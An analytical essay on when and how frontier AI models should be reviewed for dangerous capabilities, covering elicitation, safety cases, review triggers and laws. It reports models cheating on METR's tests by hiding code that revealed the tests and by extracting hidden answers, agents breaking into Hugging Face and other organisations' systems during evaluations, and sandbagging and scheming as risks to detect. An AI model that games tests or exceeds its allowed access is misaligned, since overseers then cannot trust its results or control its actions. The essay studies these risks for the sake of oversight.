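*Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes that standards bodies draw up a common list of precursors to replace the thresholds that each company now writes for itself. Developers would also produce safety cases at several milestones. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A common list would make it easier to compare claims and harder for a company to pick a convenient precursor. But a precursor that companies agree on may still not be necessary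 for the dangerous capability, and the whole industry could then be watching for the wrong sign.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions, justify them to outside experts and stop development if the justification is inadequate. They also think nobody can properly justify several of these assumptions today, so the proposal would probably stop most work on the strongest models. Requiring developers only to publish the assumptions is easier to accept. A reviewer in March can judge whether the developer has given any reason to think its precursor is necessary, even though the reviewer cannot tell whether the finished model will be safe.

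### After post-training: the model and its tools

By the end of post-training, testers can give the model the software and tools it will have in use, which can greatly affect its results. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of tools, and it solved about 33% of the real programming problems in SWE-bench Verified. The best published system using the same model solved 62.2%. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental set-up as with the standard one. Whether a claim about a model is true can therefore depend on which tools the model has.

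How much elicitation is enough depends on where the danger comes from. If the concern is misuse by criminals, Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving testers an advantage over them, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to train it further. If these testers fail, criminals who have only the monitored product will probably fail too. If the concern is a model that acts harmfully on its own, testers have to find the real limit of its abilities, and it is unclear how they would know they had found it.

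The model might also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In one check described in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic had another Claude model search 1,000 records of dangerous-capability tests, some from half-trained checkpoints, for signs of refusal or deliberate error. Such a check can catch a model that reasons openly about holding back, but it would be less useful if the model never stated that intention.

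Other tests have become too easy. Anthropic says that Opus 4.6 has saturated its cyber tests, meaning that it scores too close to the maximum for them to track further progress. For AI research, the next capability threshold is the ability to do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. Low enough test scores would have ruled this out, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the cutoff, so Anthropic fell back on staff impressions and a survey. None of the 16 people who answered thought that the model could fully replace such a researcher with current or near-future tools. Their views are relevant because they use the model every day, but an outsider can do much less with them than with a test the model failed. Anthropic writes that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult".

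Developers may be able to learn more from an easy test by looking at how the model solved it. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers gave AI judges only the records of tasks that models had solved correctly. The judges compared each new model's solutions with those of models from the previous six months, and the researchers used these comparisons to predict how the new model would do on harder tasks. The average squared error was 5.3 times smaller than with test scores alone. When the researchers removed the models' reasoning from the records, the error roughly tripled or quadrupled in coding, cybersecurity and science. An outside reviewer using this method should therefore ask for the reasoning as well as the answers.

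The method worked less well when a new kind of model appeared. In maths and science, it failed to beat the simple baseline in four of ten earlier periods. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error when the claim is that a model lacks a capability.

### Why ability claims are ready sooner

Testers can show that a model has an ability by finding one method that works, but they can't rule the ability out because the methods tried so far have failed. Even a method that sometimes works can mislead them if they try it too few times. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 1% of independent attempts. Testers who try 20 times have about an 82% chance of seeing only failures, while a criminal who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If the testers honestly report 20 failures,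 the company could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model can't carry out the attack.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) includes an experiment with eleven models. The researchers measured how likely each model was to begin its answer with a word from a forbidden list, and used 44 prompts to forecast the highest probability that would turn up in a much larger set of prompts. For every model, the forecast was too low for at least some sizes of the larger set. At the set size where each model's forecast was worst, it was typically too low by a factor of 5 for one small model and 246 for a much larger one. A forbidden first word is a poor measure of harm, but the experiment gives an idea of how far the worst case can exceed what a short test finds.

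The developer with the half-trained model can therefore get a finding in March on an ability that the checkpoint has shown, but has to wait for the June model to get a finding on what that model cannot do. The June model may be weaker than the checkpoint, as the uneven scores of Anthropic's checkpoints suggest, but the company should assume it has the ability until tests show otherwise.

Testers usually watch a model do a safer task that they hope is a good substitute for the dangerous one. For example, they may ask it questions about biology, because nobody would let it help a novice make a real pathogen. Answering them all correctly shows that the model knows a lot of biology, but not that it could guide someone through months of laboratory work.

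Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on a set of biology tasks that covered knowledge, reasoning and applied skills. But when Anthropic ran a trial with experts, those who used Opus 4.6 got slightly less help from it and made slightly more critical errors than those who used Opus 4.5. METR has similarly found that some software agents could solve difficult programming tasks that take a person an hour, but made disastrous mistakes when they had to stock a vending machine.

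This counterpoint is correct and seriously limits the asymmetry. A proxy test may measure only some of what the dangerous task requires. If an attacker needs a model that understands virology, a model that fails the virology questions cannot help much, but one that passes may still be no help in the laboratory. Failing such a test is therefore more conclusive than passing it, which is the reverse of the usual case.

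Claims about a model's abilities are ready for review early only when the test closely resembles the danger. This is easier to achieve for cyber claims because testers can build a network and let the model attack it, though a test on a network with no defenders supports only a claim about undefended networks. In biology, a high score on written questions mainly removes one argument that the model is safe. The developer must then find another argument, but the score does not show that the model is dangerous.

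Trials with people are the obvious way to close the gap, although they can take months. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests running fewer of them. Researchers would use past trials to learn how changes in ordinary test scores relate to changes in the help people get, then estimate a new model's danger from its scores. They would run new trials only as spot checks and for models whose estimated danger passes a set limit. The Opus 4.6 result is a reason for caution, because test scores went up while the help people got went slightly down. One small difference does not refute the idea, but a reviewer should not accept such an estimate for a model that differs much from those in the trials.

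### Finished models and unsettled claims

In June 2026 METR tested the final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also supplied the model's reasoning and a version without its usual restrictions. Yet the result depended almost entirely on how METR dealt with the model's cheating (METR, 2026). In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests METR was going to use. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up.

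METR measures the time horizon at which a model succeeds half the time. It obtained three very different answers:

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

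When a model steals the answer, the attempt can be counted as a failure, left out, or counted as a success. Counting it as a failure is reasonable because the model hasn't shown that it can do the work, but this may understate its ability, since it hasn't shown that it can't. Leaving out the suspect attempts avoids having to judge the model's ability from them, but it left METR with no data for several of its long tasks. Counting them as successes makes little sense for a claim about software engineering, although for a claim about hacking, breaking into hidden files is arguably the skill being tested. METR considers none of the three resulting figures robust.

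Counting cheating as success made little difference for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, raising METR's estimate of its time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. Both figures were far below 20 hours, which METR considered too short for the dangers it was studying. For Sol, the standard estimate is below 20 hours, but its confidence interval extends above 20 hours, and the other two estimates are well above it.

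METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurement contributed little to it, and predictions from cyber trends had recently been badly wrong. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that drew on its confidential information, though METR says the company's review led to no changes in its conclusions. A reviewer could reasonably call the claim probable, and should then say which evidence would have to be wrong for it to be false. Waiting another month would not have helped much without harder tasks that are also harder to cheat on.

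In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developer does not share. The company argued that to cause such harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, a working knowledge of what it is and how people are watching it. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

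Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found that the headline claim was much broader than this evidence. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or said whether "the model" included long-term memory and tools. It also had not said whether "internal deployment" meant use by a research team or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but weak support for the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. They reached the same two conclusions about situational awareness, and noted that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging.

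Another objection is that severe harm does not require stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software change cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Nobody had to hide either change, because both went through normal channels and the ordinary checks failed. These were accidents, so they do not show that a scheming model would succeed, but they do show that one change by someone with the right access can do enormous damage before anyone reacts. A model that made such a change on purpose might not need to stay hidden afterwards.

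The criticism partly depends on what the safety case was for. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had published it as research, and they applied the stricter standard for a deployment decision. They also praised the company for setting out its argument openly and identifying some weaknesses in it, which made the review possible.

Reviewers could have reached a finding on the narrower claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the tools it had in the tests, did not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed. That claim is much less useful to someone deciding whether to let the model work on Google's software. To support the broader claim, DeepMind would need tests in more realistic conditions and a description of what the model would have access to and who would check its work.

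## The costs of reviewing late and of reviewing early

Later tests usually establish more, so a reviewer who cared only about being right would wait for the finished model. But while the reviewer waits, employees may already be using that model and thieves may be trying to steal it. Early review has drawbacks too, and developers bear them whether the model is safe or dangerous.

### Harm before release

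METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, makes the fullest case against waiting. Most company safety policies at the time relied on testing models before public release, as carmakers crash-test a new car before selling it. METR thought this approach suited products that mainly endanger their users. A powerful AI model can also harm people who have never used it, even before its release.

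METR described three ways a model could cause harm before its release. Outsiders could steal the weights and use the model for harm. Employees could misuse it in secret. The model could also pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging AI research or copying itself to computers outside the company's control, perhaps while it was still in training. If any of these happens in April, a test in late May is too late to prevent it.

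Theft is the hardest of these risks to reverse. A company can stop outsiders from misusing a model by taking it offline, and can stop staff from misusing it by withdrawing their access. But the weights are worth stealing even if nobody is using them, so the risk of theft begins once the model exists and lasts until the company secures or deletes it. A capability review can only show the company how much security the model needs, which is most useful to know before training is complete.

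METR wanted developers to secure their existing model weights before building anything more powerful, and to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It still considered testing before release necessary.

Some evidence suggests that outsiders can get access to unfinished models. According to Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*, an article in the French trade press, intruders broke into Fireworks, a company that runs and trains open models for its customers, in October 2026 and viewed the unfinished weights of some customers' models. At least nine platforms for AI developers reported intrusions that month. This is weak evidence about how easily someone could steal weights from the leading developers, because they may guard them much better and nothing suggests that the models at Fireworks were dangerous.

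### Two disclosures in July 2026

The evidence about unintended behaviour is stronger. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, announced that an AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models.

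Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models had done this during an evaluation. Altman called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI later added, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that the models had also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and that the main one was a research model for internal use only. METR also investigated and estimated that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). These numbers are approximate because some of the agents' activity was not recorded and METR used other AI agents to help read the logs.

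OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. In the most serious case, a model reached several hundred rows of a company's live data. Another incident affected 15 real systems. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic discovered them only on 24 July, after examining 141,006 test runs. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing, and Anthropic was still trying to contact the third.

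The OpenAI incident supports METR's argument particularly well. The main model was never meant for the public, so a review due shortly before release would never have happened. A company that reviews only the models it plans to sell can overlook its most capable model.

However, both companies' models did this harm during the kind of tests that a review depends on. If the developers had run the same tests in the same conditions three months earlier, the intrusions might simply have happened then. Anthropic concluded that evaluation environments need the same standard of security as any other system that runs its models. The incidents therefore support earlier security more clearly than earlier review. The known damage was also far less severe than the catastrophes that capability thresholds are meant to prevent, though a cybersecurity executive quoted in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked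 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) expects more such incidents.

### Weights, deadlines and late warnings

A late reviewer's mistake does the most harm when the company is about to publish the model's weights, because the company cannot withdraw the model or add a filter afterward. Removing the safeguards from such a model can also cost as little as $200, according to *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from the think tank Centre for Future Generations.

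A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, stresses the large benefits of open models. Instead of a ban on publishing any weights, it considers a narrower rule against publishing the weights of a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. A reviewer who applies such a rule has to be right the first time, so it makes sense to start early enough to repeat a doubtful test.

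Late review also happens when the company most wants to hear that the model is safe. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, attribute part of this pressure to the advantage of being first. A system with many users attracts more, and a developer that can guess when its rivals will release a model may treat that date as its own deadline. Testing time is easy to cut. Staff under a tight deadline may also dismiss a warning as a false alarm and spend their remaining time justifying the dismissal.

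The Centre for Future Generations cites a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian after engineers had disabled its emergency brake. They worried the brake would make the car seem overcautious beside its competitors. We can't infer from one crash how often AI companies give in to similar pressure, and OpenAI did pause some of its work around GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. But an outside reviewer shouldn't rely on a company's willingness to stop in the last two weeks before release.

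Even a company willing to stop needs time to fix the problem. Suppose a reviewer finds in late May that the model due in June can take over a corporate network, and that adequate safeguards would take three months to build. The company must postpone the launch until late August or release the model without them. An uncertain warning in March would have let it start building the safeguards then. The Carnegie Endowment primer cites Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready when its models needed stronger protection.

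### What early review costs

However, the March warning might have been wrong. The Carnegie Endowment notes that a model can do well on a test because it has memorised similar problems. Developers may also choose to act before a model reaches the capability threshold, to leave a margin for error. Some of the models that prompt this early action will never reach the threshold, so the developer will have built unneeded safeguards and perhaps delayed a harmless model.

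The delay also hurts customers. People who repair software flaws, for example, can't use a model that is good at finding them until the developer releases it. Managers who have twice postponed a launch over false alarms will also be harder to persuade the third time, when the danger may be real.

A review can cause delay even if it finds nothing. If the developer stops training for two weeks while reviewers examine a checkpoint, thousands of expensive chips may sit idle. The developer can avoid this by giving the reviewers a copy and continuing to train, but their findings will then be about a two-week-old model. A careful company may also wait while a careless one goes ahead. The Carnegie Endowment primer allows that early voluntary commitments might include an escape clause for this problem. Reviewers should be somewhat suspicious of the argument that a company can't wait because its competitors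 won't, since any company that wants to release a model quickly can make it.

Early review can expose secrets too. To test an unfinished model properly, an outside reviewer may need a version without safeguards and records of its reasoning. If the developer sends these to the reviewer, thieves could steal them from either one. Fireworks' customers had also entrusted unfinished weights to another company. Anthropic's incidents involved an outside evaluator's test environment, Irregular's, so even a specialist's systems may be less secure than the developer assumes.

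METR generally wants more openness but accepts that keeping a model secret gives it some protection. It compares disclosing capabilities to the responsible disclosure of a software flaw, where the finder doesn't have to announce the flaw immediately. A reviewer can limit the exposure by testing on the developer's machines and publishing later, but then depends more on the developer, which controls the equipment and could restrict what the reviewer sees.

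Early review also takes the time of evaluators, who are scarce. Suppose an institute has enough staff for twelve reviews a year. It can examine twelve finished models, or four models at three stages each. If it chooses the second, eight of its twelve reviews will cover versions that nobody outside the company that built them will ever use, and eight other models will get no review.

Evaluators use their time better by building tests early than by issuing findings early, because a good test can work for many models while a finding covers only one version. Bova and colleagues argue that an evaluator who starts building tests late must spend more money in less time to have even a moderate chance of detecting danger. The institute in the example could therefore use the spring to prepare its network simulations and save most of its formal reviews for finished models.

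Finally, an early review may give people false confidence, since the model can still gain dangerous abilities afterwards, as the Centre for Future Generations warns. If the March checkpoint fails to take over a simulated network, a manager may give the May version to thousands of employees because of that result. Without the March review, the manager would have known that nobody had checked. Bova and colleagues describe a similar risk for society as a whole: if tests show little sign of approaching danger, governments and companies may spend less on testing and encourage even faster progress.

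### How long a danger goes undetected

Bova and colleagues built a mathematical model of the delay between an AI system becoming dangerous and someone detecting it. They measure danger on a single scale, y. Nobody can directly observe the system's true level of danger, yₜ, which tends to rise over time. The level that sets off a response, y\*, is much like a capability threshold. Evaluators run a set of tests and estimate yₜ as the highest level of danger that any test detects, ŷ.

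The remaining variable is test sensitivity, r(y), the rate at which the tests detect danger around a given level y. Evaluators can raise it by building more or better tests for that level. If it has the same value, k, at every level, then the chance that the tests have still missed the crossing of the threshold is:

chance of a miss = e^(−k(yₜ − y\*))

When the system first reaches the threshold, yₜ equals y\* and the chance of a miss is 1. As the system moves further beyond the threshold, more tests can detect the danger, so the chance of a miss falls, and it falls faster if k is larger.

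In the first example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger rises by one unit in each time step. The example compares two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. The average lag is 0.5 steps with the more sensitive tests and 1.5 steps with the less sensitive ones. If a step is a month, those lags are about two weeks and about six and a half weeks.

Setting k to 2 for the more sensitive tests and 0.5 for the less sensitive ones reproduces these lags. One step after the crossing, there is a 14% chance (e⁻²) that the more sensitive tests have still not detected it, and a 61% chance (e⁻⁰·⁵) for the less sensitive ones. Four times the sensitivity cuts the average lag only to a third because the average excludes crossings that are never detected, and the less sensitive tests miss just under 10% of crossings altogether.

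This can make a bad set of tests look better than it is. In the second example, evaluators have hardly any tests for danger above level 6, so sensitivity falls to 0.1 there. The weaker tests now miss about 40% of crossings, yet their average lag drops from 1.5 steps to 1.27 because the crossings they were slowest to detect are now missed entirely. A developer that reports how quickly it usually detects danger should also report how often it expects to miss danger.

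If the threshold lies above the level where testing drops off, both sets of tests miss more than 80% of crossings. But putting every test at the threshold would be a mistake, because evaluators would have little idea how quickly systems were approaching it and might be unprepared when one got there. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests for more severe danger.

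They also simulate what happens when competition reduces spending on new tests. At first the estimates are accurate, because the early tests still cover what the systems can do. Then the systems develop capabilities that those tests don't cover, and the estimates become badly wrong just beyond the threshold. Because the early estimates were accurate, people could wrongly think they understand the danger.

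All these numbers are illustrations. Bova and colleagues say the sensitivity of real tests is hard to work out, and they leave a full case study to later work. They also assume that tests never raise false alarms. Under that assumption, more testing can only help, so a developer cannot use the equations to judge whether an early test is worth the false alarms it might raise.

### A worked example

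A simple calculation with invented numbers can include false alarms. One model in ten is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model counts as a loss of 100, a false alarm as a loss of 5, and internal use of a dangerous model that no review has caught as a loss of 10. A test before internal use catches 60% of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 20% of safe ones. A test before release catches 90% and gives a false alarm for 10%. The developer holds back any model that sets off an alarm. The calculation leaves out the cost of running the tests.

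| Review | Dangerous model released | False alarms | Dangerous internal use | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early only | 0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = 4.00 | 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.90 | 0.1 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.40 | 5.30 |
| Late only | 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1.00 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.45 | 0.1 × 10 = 1.00 | 2.45 |
| Both, with independent errors | 0.1 × 0.04 × 100 = 0.40 | 0.9 × 0.28 × 5 = 1.26 | 0.1 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.40 | 2.06 |
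| Both, if the early test also missed every model the late test misses | 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1.00 | 0.9 × 0.28 × 5 = 1.26 | 0.1 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.40 | 2.66 |

If the developer can do only one review, the late one is much better. Early review reduces the loss from internal use from 1.00 to 0.40, but it lets through four times as many dangerous models.

If dangerous internal use has a cost of x, early review costs 4.9 + 0.04x and late review costs 1.45 + 0.1x. Early review is therefore better only if x exceeds 57.5, which is more than half the cost of a dangerous release. The 0.04x is included because 40% of dangerous models pass the early test, and these do the same harm inside the company as unreviewed ones. Leaving it out, on the assumption that a model that passes early review is safe for staff to use, would wrongly lower the threshold to 34.5.

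For a research model that the company will never release, the choice is between early review and no review. The expected loss is 0.9 + 0.04x with early review and 0.1x with no review, so early review has the lower expected loss when x exceeds 15.

With both reviews, a dangerous model reaches the public only if both tests miss it. If the tests' errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.4 × 0.1, or 4%. The chance that at least one test gives a false alarm on a safe model is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 28%. The total is 2.06, somewhat better than late review alone.

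The errors may well not be independent. Both teams might use the same weak prompts, or the model might deliberately underperform both times. In the worst case, the early test misses every dangerous model that the late test misses, so it prevents no additional dangerous releases. Compared with late review alone, the early test still saves 0.60 on internal use but adds 0.81 in false alarms, which leaves the developer 0.21 worse off.

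The early review is worth doing here if it catches more than 21% of the dangerous models that the late test would miss. If the two reviews' errors are independent, it catches 60% of them. A developer that pays for two reviews should therefore give them to different teams with different tools, and ask each to look for different ways of causing the same harm. If the same team repeats its March tests in May, the second round adds much less evidence than it seems to.

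Overlapping false alarms have the opposite effect. The total of 2.66 assumes that the two tests raise false alarms independently. If every safe model that sets off the late test has already set off the early one, false alarms add 0.90 to the total instead of 1.26. The total then drops to 2.30, and the second review is worthwhile again.

The result also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only one model in a hundred is dangerous, late review alone costs about 0.70, while two reviews with independent errors cost about 1.47, nearly all of it from false alarms. Two full reviews of every model would be wasteful, but they would be reasonable for a model the developer already has grounds to suspect.

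The developer can also do less in response to an early alarm. Suppose it responds only by restricting internal use, with a loss of 1 if the model is safe, and bases the release decision on the late test alone. The expected loss is then 1.00 from dangerous releases, 0.45 from late false alarms, 0.40 from internal use and 0.18 from needless restrictions, or 2.03 in total. This is slightly lower than with two full reviews whose errors are independent, and it doesn't depend on whether the two tests miss the same models. This approach remains better than late review alone as long as the loss from a needless restriction is less than about 3.3.

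## What sets off a review: compute, calendar, training and release

Policies and laws name a trigger, an event or date that makes a review due, because a developer deciding case by case would often be doing so with a launch date approaching. Since 2023, companies and legislators have tried using amounts of computation, calendar dates, steps in training and the release of a model as triggers. Each trigger misses some dangerous models, so a policy's choice of triggers matters.

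### Compute: a review after every fourfold increase

Models trained with more computation are generally more capable, so a developer can use computation to decide roughly when a review is due. The usual measure is effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a company trains a new model with three times as much computation as the last one, and its algorithms have become three times as efficient, effective compute has grown ninefold.

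Anthropic adopted this trigger in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. It committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training. It also wanted a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the level at which a test would raise the alarm and the level at which a model would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model passes the alarm level just after a test. The next test then comes at four times that level, when effective compute would still have to grow by a factor of 1.5 before the model became dangerous.

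This arithmetic meets Barnett and Thiergart's condition that the gap between warning and danger be larger than the gap between tests. But it works only if the company knows how quickly the dangerous ability grows with compute. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough for anyone to say how large a buffer should be.

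Other companies chose different intervals. OpenAI (2023) introduced its Preparedness Framework that December and planned new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model.

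How often such a trigger goes off depends on how fast compute grows:

reviews per year = log(yearly growth) / log(interval)

If training compute grows fivefold a year, a review at every fourfold increase means log 5 / log 4, or 1.16, reviews a year, which is about one every ten months. If better algorithms also triple efficiency each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and a review at every fourfold increase in effective compute happens about every six months.

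| Interval | Time between reviews, compute growing 5x a year | Time between reviews, effective compute growing 15x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2x (OpenAI, 2023) | 5.2 months | 3.1 months |
| 4x (Anthropic, 2023) | 10.3 months | 6.1 months |
| 6x (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 13.4 months | 7.9 months |

In practice the reviews would not be evenly spaced, because a company trains separate models, each much larger than the last. Suppose the developer's June model takes ten times the effective compute of its predecessor. If each fourfold increase triggers a review, the first would come when training is 40% complete. The next would come at sixteen times the predecessor's compute, which this model never reaches, so the reviewer would examine a checkpoint but not the finished model.

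A compute trigger works best when progress comes mainly from larger pre-training runs. The developer knows its computing budget in advance, so it can book testers for the week when the run will reach the next interval, without waiting for someone to notice anything worrying.

A compute threshold works badly when a model improves with little added computation. A round of reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good answers, might add a fifth to the compute already used. That is a factor of 1.2, far below the threshold of 4, even if the model becomes much better at breaking into networks. New tools may improve a model without any training. Better tools nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on real programming problems, but they would not have counted toward the threshold.

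In principle, a developer could convert these gains into effective compute by estimating how much extra pre-training would have produced the same improvement. But the developer would have to test the improved model to make that estimate, so the estimate couldn't serve as the trigger for testing.

OpenAI has run into a similar difficulty with a different measure. In December 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass one. The Greek technology press article *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026) reports that OpenAI favours perplexity as the basis for these limits, alongside other evaluations.

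Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it measures the model itself rather than the resources used to train it. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values also come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A reviewer would still need another trigger for improvements that perplexity misses.

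### Calendar: from quarterly tests to Risk Reports

Anthropic's 2023 policy had such a trigger. It also required tests every three months, to catch gains from post-training and new tools. A fixed date is useful because nobody can dispute when it arrives. Regular tests also catch a series of small improvements, none of which would justify a review alone.

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the testing interval from three months to six months of accumulated post-training improvements and kept the fourfold compute trigger. It had found that the shorter interval led teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive testing and better methods. This is a reasonable argument for fewer reviews, since a team that spends every quarter repeating its old tests has little time to build the ones it will need for the next model.

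In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve company policies in December 2025 against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. On how often they promised to evaluate their models, seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less because they did not commit to a regular schedule. Anthropic scored 100% because it was the only one to specify both a fixed period and an amount of compute. The Korean company Naver scored 90% for promising to evaluate its models every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold.

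These scores are based on what companies had written down, and Stelling and colleagues warn that practice may differ. A full score for frequency is also weak evidence that the rest of a policy is strong. Anthropic had the highest overall score of the twelve companies, at only 34%.

Less than three months later, Anthropic dropped the intervals that had earned it full marks. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February, has no compute interval. Instead, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models, and any internal model that could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models. It describes the evidence about each model's capabilities, the safeguards in place and Anthropic's reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the risks.

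The calendar therefore now sets how often Anthropic explains its risks rather than how often it tests. The consequences of a bad result changed too. In the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 limits its firm promise of delay to certain situations, such as when Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

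Two further triggers apply between Risk Reports. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. It must also publish such a discussion within 30 days of determining that an internal model is risky enough to be covered.

The second of these is valuable because it does not depend on a release. But the 30 days begin when Anthropic makes its determination, not when staff start using the model, so a company that takes two months to decide whether a model is risky enough has three months in total to publish. Anthropic has also narrowed the trigger. Under version 3.0, a significant risk from weapons production was enough for an internal model to qualify. Anthropic revised its rules for these updates in May 2026, and version 3.4, effective 8 July, counts only risks from automated research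 or from a model acting against its developer's intentions. An internal model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but raised no other concern would not qualify until its release. That seems a mistake, because someone could steal it before then.

Version 3.4 also lets each Risk Report describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic released a model the day after that cutoff, and reports were six months apart, almost seven months could pass before a Risk Report covered the model, unless Anthropic judged it significantly more capable than its predecessors. Anthropic would normally publish a system card in the meantime, but the card need not give the same assessment of overall risk.

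*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". This is fair for the safety goals that Anthropic publishes alongside the reports, which the company does not treat as hard commitments, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It is less fair for the reporting interval, since anybody can check whether a report appeared within six months. The policy's weak points are "significantly more capable" and "significantly exceed", because Anthropic decides what they mean.

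Capabilities can also change a lot in six months. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the cyber tasks a model can complete become about 2.4 times as long in six months and nearly six times as long in a year. A finding that was correct by a wide margin in January could be wrong by July.

This is an even stronger argument against reviewing capabilities yearly. Illinois's SB 315 sets a yearly date for outside audits, but an auditor who comes once a year will miss any model that a developer releases and replaces between visits.

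A yearly review makes more sense for procedural questions, such as whether the company ran the tests it had promised. The answer stays valid when the next model appears, and the auditor can check it from records. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own main procedures. The review does not examine whether Anthropic's judgements about risk were right.

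### Release: what the law requires on launch day

Most legal duties depend on a model's release. Release is easy to observe, so a company can hardly hide that a review is due. The model and its safeguards should have stopped changing by then. Release also gives many more people access to any dangerous capability.

Three laws set the main deadlines for a company working in Europe and the United States. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 are in force, and New York's RAISE Act will follow on 1 January 2027. Developers can sign the voluntary European Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

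| Rule | What makes the duty due | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notification | Training compute passes 10²⁵ operations, or the developer learns that it will | Two weeks | In force |
| Code of Practice, Model Report | The developer puts the model on the European market | By that day, or up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim report | Applies to companies that signed |
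| Code of Practice, update | The grounds for accepting the model's risk no longer hold, or six months pass for the most capable models | Before release, if the developer is deliberately changing the model | Applies to companies that signed |
| SB 53, transparency report | The developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one | Before deployment or at the same time | In force |
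| SB 53, summary of risks from internal use | Calendar | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | In force |
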